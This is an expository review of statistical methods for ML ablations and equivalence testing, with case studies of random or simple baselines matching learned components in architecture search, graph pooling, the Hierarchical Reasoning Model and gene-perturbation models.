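Small ablations may have only a handful of discordant pairs, in which case the result can depend on the version of McNemar's test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the "exact" version, the traditional choice for small samples, because it misses too many real differences. In one medical study of 21 children, the exact version gave p = 0.070 and the "mid-p" version, which they prefer, gave p = 0.039.

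Pairing helps because some scenes are harder than others, and both versions of the system face the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for language model tests, where the pairs are answers to the same question:

variance of difference = (Var A + Var B − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n

When A and B have equal variance, pairing reduces the variance of their difference by a fraction equal to their correlation. The benefit is modest for this robot, because the correlation is only 0.2. Two runs of the unchanged policy on the same hammer scene had different outcomes about 40% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 50% for runs on unrelated scenes.

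Here the pairs were more useful for controlling for differences between launches. Sheng and colleagues launched the same code on the same 324 hammer pairs eleven times, and the policy's success rate without help ranged over 14.5 points, more than sampling error should produce. They could not find the cause. Comparing the corrector's success rate from one launch with the policy's rate from another could therefore create or erase an effect as large as the corrector's. Running both halves of each pair in the same launch removes from the comparison whatever affects both equally.

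McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but the 972 pairs come from only 324 scenes. Sheng and colleagues therefore used a cluster bootstrap. They drew 324 scenes at random, with repeats allowed, kept the three pairs from each scene together, and calculated the net effect. They did this 20,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For the hammer task, the interval is 9.4 to 17.7 points. Treating all pairs as independent gives about 9.3 to 17.6, so grouping the pairs by scene hardly changed the interval.

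Clusters of related questions can matter a great deal in other tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and Miller found that allowing for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error. With very few clusters, even sound methods may disagree. *FIRE* (2026), a study of language model agents, reports both results for a comparison over 14 tasks in which the bootstrap interval excludes zero but a permutation test gives p = 0.061.

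### "No difference detected" and "no difference"

The timer and script gained 1.8 points more than the corrector on the hammer task, which is well within the noise. This doesn't show that they perform equally well, because a real difference can also give a non-significant result when there is too little data. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call inferring equality from a non-significant result one of the most widespread misreadings in science.

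*Outcome Monitors* (2026) compares warnings given to language model agents when a tool has silently failed with the same warnings given at placebo moments. On 57 tasks with each of two models, correct timing added 0.88 points (p = 1.0). The 95% interval runs from −4.39 to 6.14, so the experiment does not rule out a gain of six points or a loss of four.

An equivalence test can support a claim that two systems, A and B, perform alike. The researcher first chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that A is worse than B by at least the margin and one of the hypothesis that A is better by at least the margin. If both tests reject their hypotheses at the 5% level, the systems are equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely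 inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

Combining an equivalence test with an ordinary significance test gives four possible outcomes (Lakens, 2017, *Equivalence Tests*). Two systems can be found different, equivalent, both or neither. "Both" means that the difference is real but too small to matter, and "neither" means that the data are inconclusive.

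Sheng and colleagues set a margin of ±5 points before running the test scenes. Comparing success rates directly put the timer and script 0.7 points ahead, with a 90% interval from −2.6 to +4.0, which is within the margin. But they had tested the corrector and the script in separate launches, and success rates drift between launches. To correct for this, they also compared each system's gain over the policy alone in its own launch. This put the script 1.9 points ahead, but the interval extended outside the margin. Their rule for such conflicts was to accept the weaker conclusion, so they reported "no difference detected".

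They then repeated the experiment with both systems in the same launch, on all 972 hammer pairs. The estimates again slightly favoured the script, and neither comparison established equivalence. Of the four intervals from the two experiments, only one fell inside the margin.

Replacing the stall monitor with the timer, while keeping a trained corrector, passed the equivalence test. Across three tasks and 1,944 pairs, success changed by −2.2 points, with a 95% interval from −4.6 to 0.3. The 90% interval, roughly −4.3 to −0.1, fits inside the margin but excludes zero, so the timer was probably a little worse. On the left-hand placement task, the change was −4.8 points, with an interval from −8.5 to −1.2. The monitor is itself a hand-written rule, so this result compares a complicated rule with a simple one and doesn't measure the value of the trained corrector.

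The same reasoning applies to the three tasks on which the corrector had no detectable effect. For the QR code and right-hand placement tasks, even the 95% intervals lie within ±5 points, so a larger average effect is unlikely. For left-hand placement, the interval reaches 5.6 points. Sheng and colleagues claimed only that they had detected no effect. They also noted that the averages include successful episodes in which no alarm fired, which dilutes any effect the corrector has when it acts.

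The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, which is the largest difference that still counts as negligible. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares five ways of routing text through a language model made of many sub-networks. With a margin of 0.02 in the model's loss (its prediction error), five of the ten pairs of routing methods were equivalent, and with a margin of 0.03 all ten were. A researcher who set the margin after seeing the data could therefore pick one that gave the result they wanted.

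Ideally, the margin reflects how large a difference would matter in practice. Sheng and colleagues instead based theirs on an early estimate of how much success rates drift. Their five-point margin is 37% of the corrector's 13.5-point gain on the hammer task, so a script that scored four points below the corrector could still count as equivalent with enough data. They acknowledged this and wrote that "equivalent" in their study means only that the benchmark results cannot distinguish two systems.

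### How many pairs a tie needs

A researcher can estimate in advance whether an equivalence test has a reasonable chance of passing. Following Lakens's formula for paired data, if the true difference is zero, the number of independent pairs needed is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × d / m²

where *d* is the share of pairs that are discordant and *m* is the margin. For a 5% error rate on each side, z₁ is 1.645, and for an 80% chance of passing (80% power), z₂ is 1.282. In the robot study, two runs on the same seeds disagreed in 38% to 44% of episodes. With *d* = 0.42 and *m* = 0.05, the formula gives 8.56 × 0.42 / 0.0025, or about 1,440 pairs.

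With the study's 972 pairs per task, two identical systems would pass the equivalence test about 55% of the time. If one were truly two points better, still well inside the five-point margin, they would pass only about 38% of the time. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would quadruple the required number of pairs to about 5,760, because the formula divides by the margin squared.

The comparison that corrected for drift was far less likely to show equivalence. It subtracts one net effect from another, so it includes the noise of both. If each net effect has a standard error of 2.1 points, as the interval for the corrector implies, and their errors are independent, the 90% interval extends about 4.9 points either side of the estimate and fits inside ±5 only if the estimate is almost exactly zero. The test was therefore close to certain to fail whether or not the corrector and the script differ,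 so its failure is hardly evidence that they do.

Large differences take much less data to detect. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hand research, gives 57 as the number of matched pairs needed to detect a 20-point difference. That figure fits policies that disagree in about 30% of pairs. If they disagreed in 42%, about 80 pairs would be needed.

Adding pairs until the result becomes clear is not safe. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) warns that extending a test after looking at the data can amount to accidental p-hacking, because each look is another chance for noise to cross the significance threshold. The paper offers a sequential test that allows repeated looks and needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing methods.

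Chance affects training as well as episodes, so training a component again from a different random starting point gives a different component. Sheng and colleagues trained the deployed version of the corrector from three starting points, and its gain on the hammer task ranged from 13.4 to 17.4 points. The timer and script gained 15.3 points, less than the best of the three. The 972 pairs therefore compare the script with only one of the correctors the training method could produce.

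Conclusions about a training method depend most on the number of training runs, and more test cases cannot make up for too few runs. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, reanalysed a comparison of two training methods with two runs each. The methods' AUROCs differed by less than 0.006, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 did not establish that they were equivalent (p = 0.33). They calculated that the test had only about a 3% chance of passing. An 80% chance would take 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical. The required number of runs is very uncertain (95% range 4 to 3,542) because so few runs give a poor estimate of the variation between runs.

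### Many comparisons and unequal tuning

A study that makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) notes that comparing every pair among *k* systems takes *k*(*k* − 1)/2 tests. The six interventions that Sheng and colleagues tried on the hammer task therefore allow 15. Holm's method, a common correction, compares the smallest of *m* p-values with 0.05/*m*, the next smallest with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies such corrections to every comparison it runs, including those that a researcher may not report.

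Sheng and colleagues report that they made no correction for multiple comparisons. Their gain on the hammer task is strong enough to survive one, but their component ablations are less secure. In eight ablations on three tasks, 5 of the 24 intervals exclude zero, when chance alone would produce about one. Some of these effects are probably real, but the data don't show which. The timer's equivalence result is also fragile, because a simple correction for eight equivalence tests would extend its interval to about −5.3 points, just outside the margin. The two one-sided tests within a single equivalence test need no correction, because both must succeed.

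Writing down the analysis in advance limits another kind of selection. The corrector's average gain over the four tasks was 6.9 points in an earlier round on development scenes, but only 3.9 points in the preregistered test, which used the same configuration and five times as many pairs.

The two systems were also tuned unequally, which can decide a comparison by itself. Sheng and colleagues used development scenes to choose the corrector's training run, how long it keeps control and how fully it overrides the policy. The script only inherited the 40-step duration. This favoured the corrector, so its failure to win is more informative than if the script had received the extra tuning. However, the deployed corrector was not the best one available. Adding a fourth task to its training data had lowered its hammer-task performance by 7.6 points in one experiment, but by only 2.7 points in the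 later replication, with an interval that included zero.

The corrector may also have learned much the same behaviour as the script. When the planning program's first rescue attempt failed, the program moved the arm back and planned again. Such retreats produced 27 of the 87 rescues from the first three training tasks. If the corrector learned to retreat, its training worked, but a short script can do the same job.

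### How far the robot result extends

The study covers one policy in simulation, and the comparison between the corrector and the script rests mainly on one task. Other tasks may respond to different settings. When the alarm came 10% earlier, the corrector gained 8.3 points on left-hand placement over 324 pairs, but this was not significantly better than its result with the original timing. On a physical robot, an unnecessary retreat could also cause a collision. In simulation, the script already turned more successes into failures than the placebo did on that task, by 12.6 points.

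*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) also supports the idea that going back and trying again is a strong baseline. It reports that a return-and-retry method reduced failures by 19% to 48% on LIBERO-Long, another simulated benchmark, without retraining the policy or using learned recovery behaviour.

Sheng and colleagues tested no recovery method from outside their own laboratory, and their corrector cannot see the scene. A method with more information might do better. *ForkCast* (2026), for example, uses a model to predict the results of several possible repairs, then picks the most promising one. It raised the success rate of the same π0.5 policy on five RoboTwin tasks in which the researchers had blocked the camera's view or made objects slip. Nobody has yet compared it with the timer and script under the same conditions.

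In another paired test, a learned trigger did beat a random one. In *AEGIS*, Chen (2026) trained a probe on a weak robot policy's activations to predict failure and call in a stronger policy. Of 646 episodes that the weak policy had failed alone, this system recovered 10.1%, compared with 5.1% for calls at random moments and 4.6% for a control that matched both the amount of help and its typical timing. The probe's advantage over each control remained significant after Holm's correction for three planned comparisons. Lucky re-runs cannot explain this advantage, because they would also have helped the controls. The evidence comes from one simulated benchmark and a company preprint by a single author.

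## Learned parts of models that a random or fixed part could replace

When a random or fixed part does as well as a learned one, the learned part may have learned nothing useful, or it may have learned something the task did not require. The first case points to a fault in training, but in the second the part could still be useful for another task. To tell which happened, researchers have to inspect the part's output or test it on a task where what it learned should improve results.

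### Architecture search against random search

Neural architecture search automates the design of neural networks. A researcher defines a search space, usually a small building block with several nodes. Each node applies one of a few operations to the output of an earlier node. A search algorithm then picks a design from this space, and the researcher trains it from scratch and tests it. The learned component is the search policy, which uses training results to favour some designs over others. Among the leading methods of the late 2010s, ENAS trained its policy by reinforcement learning and DARTS by gradient descent.

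The ENAS and DARTS papers compared their methods with random search, but the ENAS paper tried only one random design, and the DARTS paper tried 8 on a language task and 24 on an image task. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much computing as DARTS and used it to try far more designs. One version started training many random designs, dropped the weakest early and trained the rest for longer. It tried more than 300 designs on the language-modelling dataset Penn Treebank and more than 700 on the image dataset CIFAR-10.

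The other version used weight sharing, a shortcut that DARTS and ENAS also rely on. All designs draw on a single set of weights, so the algorithm can score a new design in under a minute without training it separately. Li and Talwalkar trained the shared weights on random designs, used them to score thousands more random designs, and kept the best. Lower figures are better in both columns:

| Search method | Penn Treebank, perplexity | CIFAR-10, error |
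|---|---|---|
| Random search, as published with DARTS | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search, early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search, shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, published | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| DARTS, rerun | 55.9 | 2.78% |

Adding early stopping alone to random search closed 3.0 of the 3.7 perplexity points between the published random baseline and DARTS on Penn Treebank, and about half the gap on CIFAR-10. Random search with shared weights appeared to beat DARTS on Penn Treebank, but a second run with new random seeds did worse, with a perplexity of 56.5. On CIFAR-10, its error averaged 2.92% over six runs, slightly worse than DARTS.

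Random search needed tuning to come close to DARTS. In an intermediate test on CIFAR-10, random search with DARTS's own settings averaged 3.45% error over four trials, compared with 2.94% for DARTS. After Li and Talwalkar adjusted the settings, it averaged 3.03%. So the learned policy helped somewhat on images, but much less than the published baselines had suggested.

Both versions replaced only the policy that proposes designs, and still selected the best of hundreds or thousands of candidates. *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) used a much weaker substitute: a single design drawn at random and trained without being compared with any other, repeated with ten seeds. On Penn Treebank, validation perplexity averaged 60.1 for the random designs, 59.9 for ENAS, 60.6 for DARTS and 62.0 for NAO. NAO, which learns to predict how good a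 design will be, was significantly worse than the random designs. No difference was detected for ENAS or DARTS, but the published standard deviations imply a wide 95% interval for ENAS, from about 1.7 points better than random to 1.2 points worse.

On CIFAR-10, ENAS and NAO reached 96.8% and 96.9% accuracy, compared with 96.4% for random designs. Yu and colleagues describe this as similar performance, but their t-tests found both differences significant. ENAS's 0.4-point advantage is about a tenth of the random designs' error rate.

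The gains may have been small because the people who defined the search space had already excluded the bad designs, or because the algorithms missed better ones. To tell these explanations apart, Yu and colleagues built a space of only 32 recurrent networks and trained each one ten times, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours. For image networks, they used an existing collection of designs with known performance. The search methods failed to find the top designs in these small spaces, so there were better designs to find.

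Weight sharing, which reduces the compute needed for the search, was largely responsible for the search policies' poor results. Yu and colleagues ranked the designs by their scores with shared weights and by their true performance, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. It was −0.004 for the recurrent networks and 0.195 for the image networks, where the shared weights put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The policies were therefore learning from scores that contained almost no information about true performance for the recurrent networks and only a little for the image networks. When the researchers trained the policies on image networks without weight sharing, the policies beat random choice by a significant margin.

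Later studies found that weight sharing had at best a modest advantage in some settings. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) found that it sometimes improved on random search, but not consistently. In one setting, a run with shared weights had a 61% chance of finishing closer to the best design than a random search given the same time.

The random baseline also became harder to beat. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) studies image networks that must run within a fixed time. Most random designs would be too slow to deploy, or faster than necessary and so usually less accurate. The study therefore kept only random designs within one millisecond of the target time and compared weight-sharing search with 15 to 30 of them, which together took about as much compute to train as one run of the search.

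Current papers still use random controls. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), which uses language models to define the search space, includes a random-search ablation. Its evolutionary search normally starts from a seed design, ten variants of that seed and five random designs, whereas the ablation starts from 16 random designs. Li and Talwalkar had proposed a more informative measure, the "multiple of random search", which is how much more compute random search would need to match a method's result.

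### Learned clusters in graph networks

A graph network works on data made of nodes and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Its convolution layers mix each node's features with those of its neighbours. Many designs also have pooling layers, which merge groups of nodes to make a smaller graph. DiffPool, from *Hierarchical Graph Representation Learning with Differentiable Pooling* (2018), learns which nodes to merge. One network computes a feature vector for each node, and another computes an assignment matrix *S*, whose entry *S*ᵢₖ is the share of node *i* that goes to cluster *k*. If *Z* holds the feature vectors and *A* holds the links, the smaller graph has features *S*ᵀ*Z* and links *S*ᵀ*AS*.

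Mesquita, Souza and Kaski (2020), in *Rethinking pooling in graph neural networks*, replaced *S* with a random matrix that they drew before training and never updated. They also tested Graclus, a fixed clustering algorithm that groups nearby nodes. The substitute there ran the same algorithm on the complement of the graph, which links exactly those nodes that the original does not, so it grouped nodes with no connection between them. Each result is an average over 20 runs. The table gives accuracy on NCI1, a set of chemical compounds that the network classifies by their activity against lung cancer, and on handwritten digits that the researchers had turned into graphs:

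| Grouping of nodes | Compounds, several convolutions | Compounds, one convolution | Digits, several convolutions | Digits, one convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graclus, nearby nodes | 80.1% | 76.6% | 94.3% | 89.1% |
| Graclus, unconnected nodes | 80.2% | 74.2% | 94.5% | 81.0% |
| DiffPool, learned | 76.9% | 71.3% | 89.6% | 66.6% |
| DiffPool, random | 76.8% | 72.8% | 89.4% | 66.4% |

The substitutes matched the originals when several convolutions came before the first pooling layer, as is usual. The results were much the same for a third method, GMN. Its random assignments did clearly worse than learned ones only on IMDB-B, a set of graphs of film actors, where they scored 66.8% against 69.9%. On a version of that dataset without duplicate graphs, the random assignments scored higher, with 70.2% against 68.4%. They also made training up to ten times faster.

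Averaging all the nodes without clustering them gave 79.7% on the compounds and 95.2% on the digits, where it beat DiffPool by more than five points.

Mesquita and colleagues traced the ties to the convolutions. Each convolution makes neighbouring nodes more alike, and after a few of them all the nodes in a graph have similar feature vectors. Suppose that every node has exactly the same vector *z*. The features of cluster *k* are then

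Σᵢ *S*ᵢₖ *z* = *z* × (total share assigned to cluster *k*)

and it makes no difference which nodes the shares came from. A perfect grouping and a random one give the next layer nearly the same input.

If this explanation is right, grouping should start to matter when the nodes are less alike, which the experiments with a single convolution test. Accuracy fell for every method in the table, and grouping unconnected nodes now did worse than grouping nearby ones, by 2.4 points on the compounds and 8.1 on the digits. Information about which nodes belong together can therefore improve accuracy, although the usual networks did as well without it.

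DiffPool's learned clusters did no better than random ones even with a single convolution, where the Graclus results show that grouping mattered. This suggests that DiffPool had not learned a useful grouping. One term in its training objective is meant to make nearby nodes share a cluster, and multiplying that term by 1,000 had almost no effect on performance.

*Higher-order Clustering and Pooling for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) examined the clusters directly and found that advanced pooling methods barely beat random pooling because they do not learn structurally meaningful clusters. With two stacked pooling layers, DiffPool found none. The paper's proposed method forms clearly better clusters, but its advantage shrank in classifying whole graphs. The results also partly reflect the benchmark graphs, which are small and have few distinct communities to find.

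Supporters of pooling replied that the benchmarks were unsuitable for the test. According to *The expressive power of pooling in Graph Neural Networks* (2023), some tasks only require the network to detect a small structure, such as a particular group of atoms, and the layers before pooling can already do that, so scrambling the graph afterwards does no harm. The study set up a task that the network could not solve without the layers after pooling, and corrupted pooling significantly reduced performance on it. This is good evidence that proper pooling can matter, but it does not show that the original benchmarks needed it.

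*MDL-Pool* (2024) reports that pooling methods consistently beat a network without pooling on its datasets. This comparison only removes pooling, so it doesn't show whether random clusters would have helped as much. The paper attributes its method's success on IMDB-B to the method's ability to skip pooling when it doesn't help.

### The two levels of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Sapient, a research laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). The model has only 27 million parameters and reportedly solved 41% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. "Hierarchical" refers to its two coupled modules, which the paper describes as inspired by the brain. A slow module handles planning, a fast one handles the details, and both update a shared internal state. An outer loop feeds the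 model's output back in to refine the answer, and a learned halting signal determines when to stop.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, first checked the result. Its August 2025 analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden tasks, which it calls impressive for such a small model. The analysts then swapped the two modules for an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters and left everything else unchanged, including the outer loop. The transformer scored within about five points of HRM. The two were level with a single pass through the outer loop, and HRM moved ahead with more passes, although the gap narrowed again as the number of passes grew further.

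The two-level design may contribute less than those five points, because HRM does more computation than a transformer with the same number of parameters, and the analysts did not tune the transformer's settings. However, HRM did worse when each module took more or fewer than the original two steps.

The outer loop made a much larger difference. Allowing one round of refinement during training raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but limited to one when answering scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one pass. The choice of training data also mattered. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on the example pairs from the 400 tasks it would later face, without the other 560 tasks in the original training set, it still solved 31%.

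In this experiment, a standard transformer trained in place of HRM's modules learned to solve puzzles nearly as well as they did. This counts against the claim that the hierarchy explains the score. It does not mean that the modules learned nothing, because the substitute was also a trained network.

The test of the learned halting signal was stricter because it compared the signal with a constant 16 passes. The signal improved the score by a few points and reduced the number of passes, so learning it had some benefit.

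Later work has largely accepted this reading. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites two further ablation studies in which the separate modules were not the main reason for HRM's performance, and treats the model as a single module that runs repeatedly. The paper's several additions to HRM raised its accuracy on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9%. One of the two ablation studies is Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More*, which introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a variant of HRM, and won the first paper award in the 2025 ARC Prize competition.

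### The adversarial discriminator in a cell model

CPA, the Compositional Perturbation Autoencoder, predicts how the activity of thousands of genes in a cell changes after an intervention, such as switching a gene off. Its encoder compresses the cell's gene activity into a short vector. This vector should describe the cell's basic state without encoding the intervention, so that the model can combine the two and make predictions for combinations absent from the training data. To enforce this separation, an adversarial discriminator is trained to identify the intervention from the vector, while the encoder is trained to make this classifier fail.

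*AblateCell* (Xia, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses language model agents to rerun published cell models and then automatically remove or change their parts. At face value, CPA, one of these models, performed slightly better without its learned discriminator. Its mean squared error fell by 2.86%, and the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.913 to 0.916.

A change of 2.86% is too small to support that conclusion. It was the largest change the agents saw in five trials, but Xia and colleagues count a part as critical only if the score changes by at least 5%. They also accepted a rerun of a published model as faithful if its main results were within 5% of the original figures, and they named random seeds among the usual causes of such differences. The change is therefore within the range they expected from rerunning a model without removing anything.

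Their results for the other parts are similar. Of the 18 parts listed for three cell models, 11 changed the error by less than 5%. Five of those changes lowered the error and six raised it, roughly what chance would produce if none of the 11 parts mattered. The seven larger changes all raised the error. The largest, 89.7%, came from bypassing one of the graph networks in a model called GEARS. Xia and colleagues describe the discriminator's impact as minimal in the main text, but an appendix lists it as one of the two parts of CPA with the most leverage.

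It is also unclear whether the test required the model to separate the cell's state from the intervention, which is what the discriminator is meant to teach. The 111,122 cells are divided almost exactly into 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing, which is consistent with a random split. If so, most interventions in the test set also appear in the training set, and the model gains little from separating the two. The discriminator may therefore have achieved the separation without improving the score.

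This experiment removed the discriminator, so it cannot settle what the discriminator learned. A substitution ablation could train the discriminator on shuffled labels, so that the encoder is still trained against a discriminator, but one that has learned nothing about the interventions. Testing the original model and both ablations on combinations absent from the training data would show whether the discriminator helps with its intended task. Measuring how well a new classifier can recognise the intervention from each version's vectors would show whether the discriminator had removed any of that information.

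## How often simple baselines match published deep learning results

Replacing an entire model, rather than one part, with a simple baseline trained on the same data tests whether the reported score needed the new model. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model build baselines for 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals to see how often published results pass this test.

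### Thirty-six tasks from leading journals

The papers appeared between January 2024 and September 2026, and each used a deep learning method. The tasks included predicting how well a compound dissolves, how strongly a drug binds to a protein, and how much force a finger exerts, based on signals from electrodes in the muscles. For each task, Claude Opus 5 received a description, the training data, and the test inputs without the answers. It wrote one script, which could run for up to 30 minutes on ordinary processors, with no internet access or pretrained networks. Ellington and colleagues ran five independent attempts per task and took the median result of those that produced valid predictions.

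They measured the result as simple baseline strength:

strength = (baseline − trivial) / (deep learning − trivial)

This is a skill score in which the published model takes the place of a perfect one, so a baseline that equals the published model gets 1. On the finger-force task, the trivial predictor had an error of 5.59 and the published network 1.95. The automatic baseline's strength was 1.01, which implies an error of about 1.91:

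(1.91 − 5.59) / (1.95 − 5.59) = 3.68 / 3.64 = 1.01

The baseline matched or beat the published score on 12 of the 36 tasks. The median strength was 95.5%. The mean was lower, at 85.7%, because six tasks were below 50%. The inputs in all six were raw sequences, structure strings or atomic coordinates, so the script had to derive useful features from them. But baselines did well on several other tasks with the same kinds of input.

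A strength of 95.5% can correspond to very different gaps between the baseline's error and the published one. For the solubility task, where the trivial error was 1.10 and the published error 0.95, a baseline with this strength would have an error less than 1% above the published one. For a task on the energies of carbon chains, where the errors were 11.2 and 0.254, its error would be almost three times the published one. Strength also depends on the choice of trivial predictor. In a task on how chemicals change gene activity, the trivial predictor already had a correlation of 0.86 with the measurements, and the published model 0.97. A baseline with a correlation of 0.95 would have a strength of 79%, but if the trivial predictor had scored 0, the baseline's strength would have been 98%.

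Ellington and colleagues compared their baselines with the scores reported in the papers, without rerunning the published models or testing for equivalence. For 13 tasks, they compared their result on one split of the data with a single published figure that sometimes averaged several splits. Some of the 12 matches could therefore be luck, and so could some near misses. Even if the 36 tasks were a random sample from such papers, the share that a baseline can match could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 50%.

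The tasks were not a random sample, because they all came from open-access papers with public data. Authors who share their data may compare methods more carefully than others, or may work on problems where data are plentiful. The study also left out generative models and anything else that is hard to score as a prediction.

These baselines are only loosely "simple". The prompt specified "a reasonable baseline model", and only the limits on time and hardware restricted its complexity. Of the 157 scripts with valid predictions, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, a standard method for tabular data, and 47 used PyTorch, a neural-network library. A match may therefore sometimes show that a small neural network, written and trained in one short attempt, did as well as the published design, rather than that the task doesn't need deep learning. Even then, the match is evidence against crediting the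 design with the score.

The language model also had help from the documentation, which stated the published score in at least 23 of the 36 tasks. The score revealed no test answers, and because each attempt allowed only one run, the model could not keep adjusting its script to match it. The documentation may have helped more by describing how to set up the task. For finger forces, it specified a separate decoder for each person and direction of movement. In another experiment that withheld the documentation, strength on that task was only 0.15.

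Claude may also have seen some of the papers or datasets during training, but the same experiment gives some evidence that it did not simply recall the answers. On nine tasks, the median strength was 0.88 with the full paper and all the data, and 0.82 with the data alone. It fell to 0.17 when Claude had the abstract and the test inputs but no training data, even though it could still have used any answers it remembered.

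Other features of the study made the baselines look weaker than they could be. On nine tasks, five hours of repeated attempts raised the mean strength from 0.88 to 0.96, though the gain was not statistically significant. For one task, the published score was the best of 488 model configurations. However, the headline figures exclude failed attempts. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no valid predictions, nearly all because of ordinary programming errors. Counting these as zero lowers the mean strength to 79.6%.

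### Predicting what happens when genes are switched on or off

The baselines did even better when biologists made the comparison by hand in a single field. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep learning models that predict how gene activity in a cell changes after an intervention. Two were GEARS and CPA, the cell models from the *AblateCell* experiments. The other five were foundation models, large networks pretrained on data from large numbers of cells.

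The first test used experiments that had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The additive baseline assumes that the effects of two genes simply add up:

prediction = *y*(A) + *y*(B) − *y*(control)

Here *y* is the logarithm of a gene's activity after activating A alone, after activating B alone, or in untreated cells. If those values are 2.5, 2.3 and 2.0, the prediction for the pair is 2.5 + 2.3 − 2.0 = 2.8. The rule has no fitted parameters and uses no data on pairs, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors.

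The additive baseline cannot predict interactions, in which a pair's effect differs from the sum of the individual effects, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested whether the models could. They compared the models with an even simpler baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells, and no model beat it. This baseline can find some interactions because the most common kind is "buffering", in which the joint effect is smaller than the sum, and a prediction of no effect is always smaller than the sum. The models rarely predicted the opposite kind, in which genes reinforce each other, and were seldom right when they did.

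The second test covered genes that were not perturbed in the training data. For every such gene, the mean baseline predicts the average activity profile over all the training perturbations. No deep learning model consistently beat this baseline or a simple linear model. The paper that introduced scGPT, one of the foundation models, had made such a test look easy, but according to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, its linear model appears to have been set up to predict no change for any unseen gene.

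They also tested what the models had learned by putting gene embeddings from two foundation models into the linear model. With these embeddings, the linear model beat the mean baseline but did not consistently beat the same linear model with embeddings computed from the training data. The linear model consistently beat all the others when it used perturbation embeddings learned from experiments on a different cell line. Pretraining on perturbation data thus helped more than pretraining on large collections of ordinary cells, which added little.

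The researchers took some care to test the deep learning models fairly. They asked the models' developers to review the code, and when CPA's developers sent a correction that made the results worse, the researchers kept the original version. However, they capped fine-tuning at three days and used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), from a group at Pfizer, also reports a simple method that beat the leading deep learning models.

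### The dispute over metrics

A reply, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, attributes such results largely to how researchers score predictions. Most perturbations leave most genes nearly unchanged, so an error averaged over all genes mainly measures how well a model predicts the unaffected ones. Another common score is the correlation between predicted and measured changes from untreated cells. If perturbed cells of every kind differ from untreated ones in the same way, perhaps because any disturbance stresses them, the mean baseline captures that shared difference and scores well without using any information about which gene was perturbed.

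The reply tests each metric with a positive control, a prediction that should score well, and negative controls that should score badly. A well-calibrated metric gives the two kinds of control very different scores. Across 14 datasets and 13 metrics, the usual metrics often failed, while metrics that use ranks or give more weight to the affected genes passed. On the metrics that passed, deep learning models beat the mean, no-change and linear baselines, and sometimes even the additive baseline.

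Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze, two of the researchers on the other side, accept part of this criticism. Their workshop talk, *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* (2025), noted that shared differences from untreated cells inflate the mean baseline's correlation. Measuring changes from the average perturbed cell removes this advantage, but they found it unclear what a good baseline would then be. They also warned that scoring only the most affected genes leaves out all the negative examples, so a model is not penalized for predicting changes in genes that stay the same. Their additive result for pairs of genes held up under several metrics and choices of genes.

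Results can vary widely within one study. *OCCAM* (2026) proposes a deep learning model and compares it with four other trained models and four simple baselines, on four metrics in each of three settings. The new model ranked first in 8 of the 12 comparisons among trained models, but in only 5 when the baselines were included. It was the best of all nine at telling perturbations apart, which a constant prediction cannot do. But for one unfamiliar cell line measured with a different technique, all five trained models had errors in predicted gene activity at least ten times as large as those from predicting the average untreated cell.

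The average over a benchmark may also hide which cases need a learned model. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* measures how much of the predictable signal a simple baseline already captures for each perturbation. Across nine datasets, baselines nearly solved about 40% of the evaluations but left a reproducible signal unexplained in others. Data selection can also make a baseline look better than it is. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen used a majority vote to predict whether a gene would respond. The method was right 62% to 80% of the time on curated benchmarks but performed far worse on the full data.

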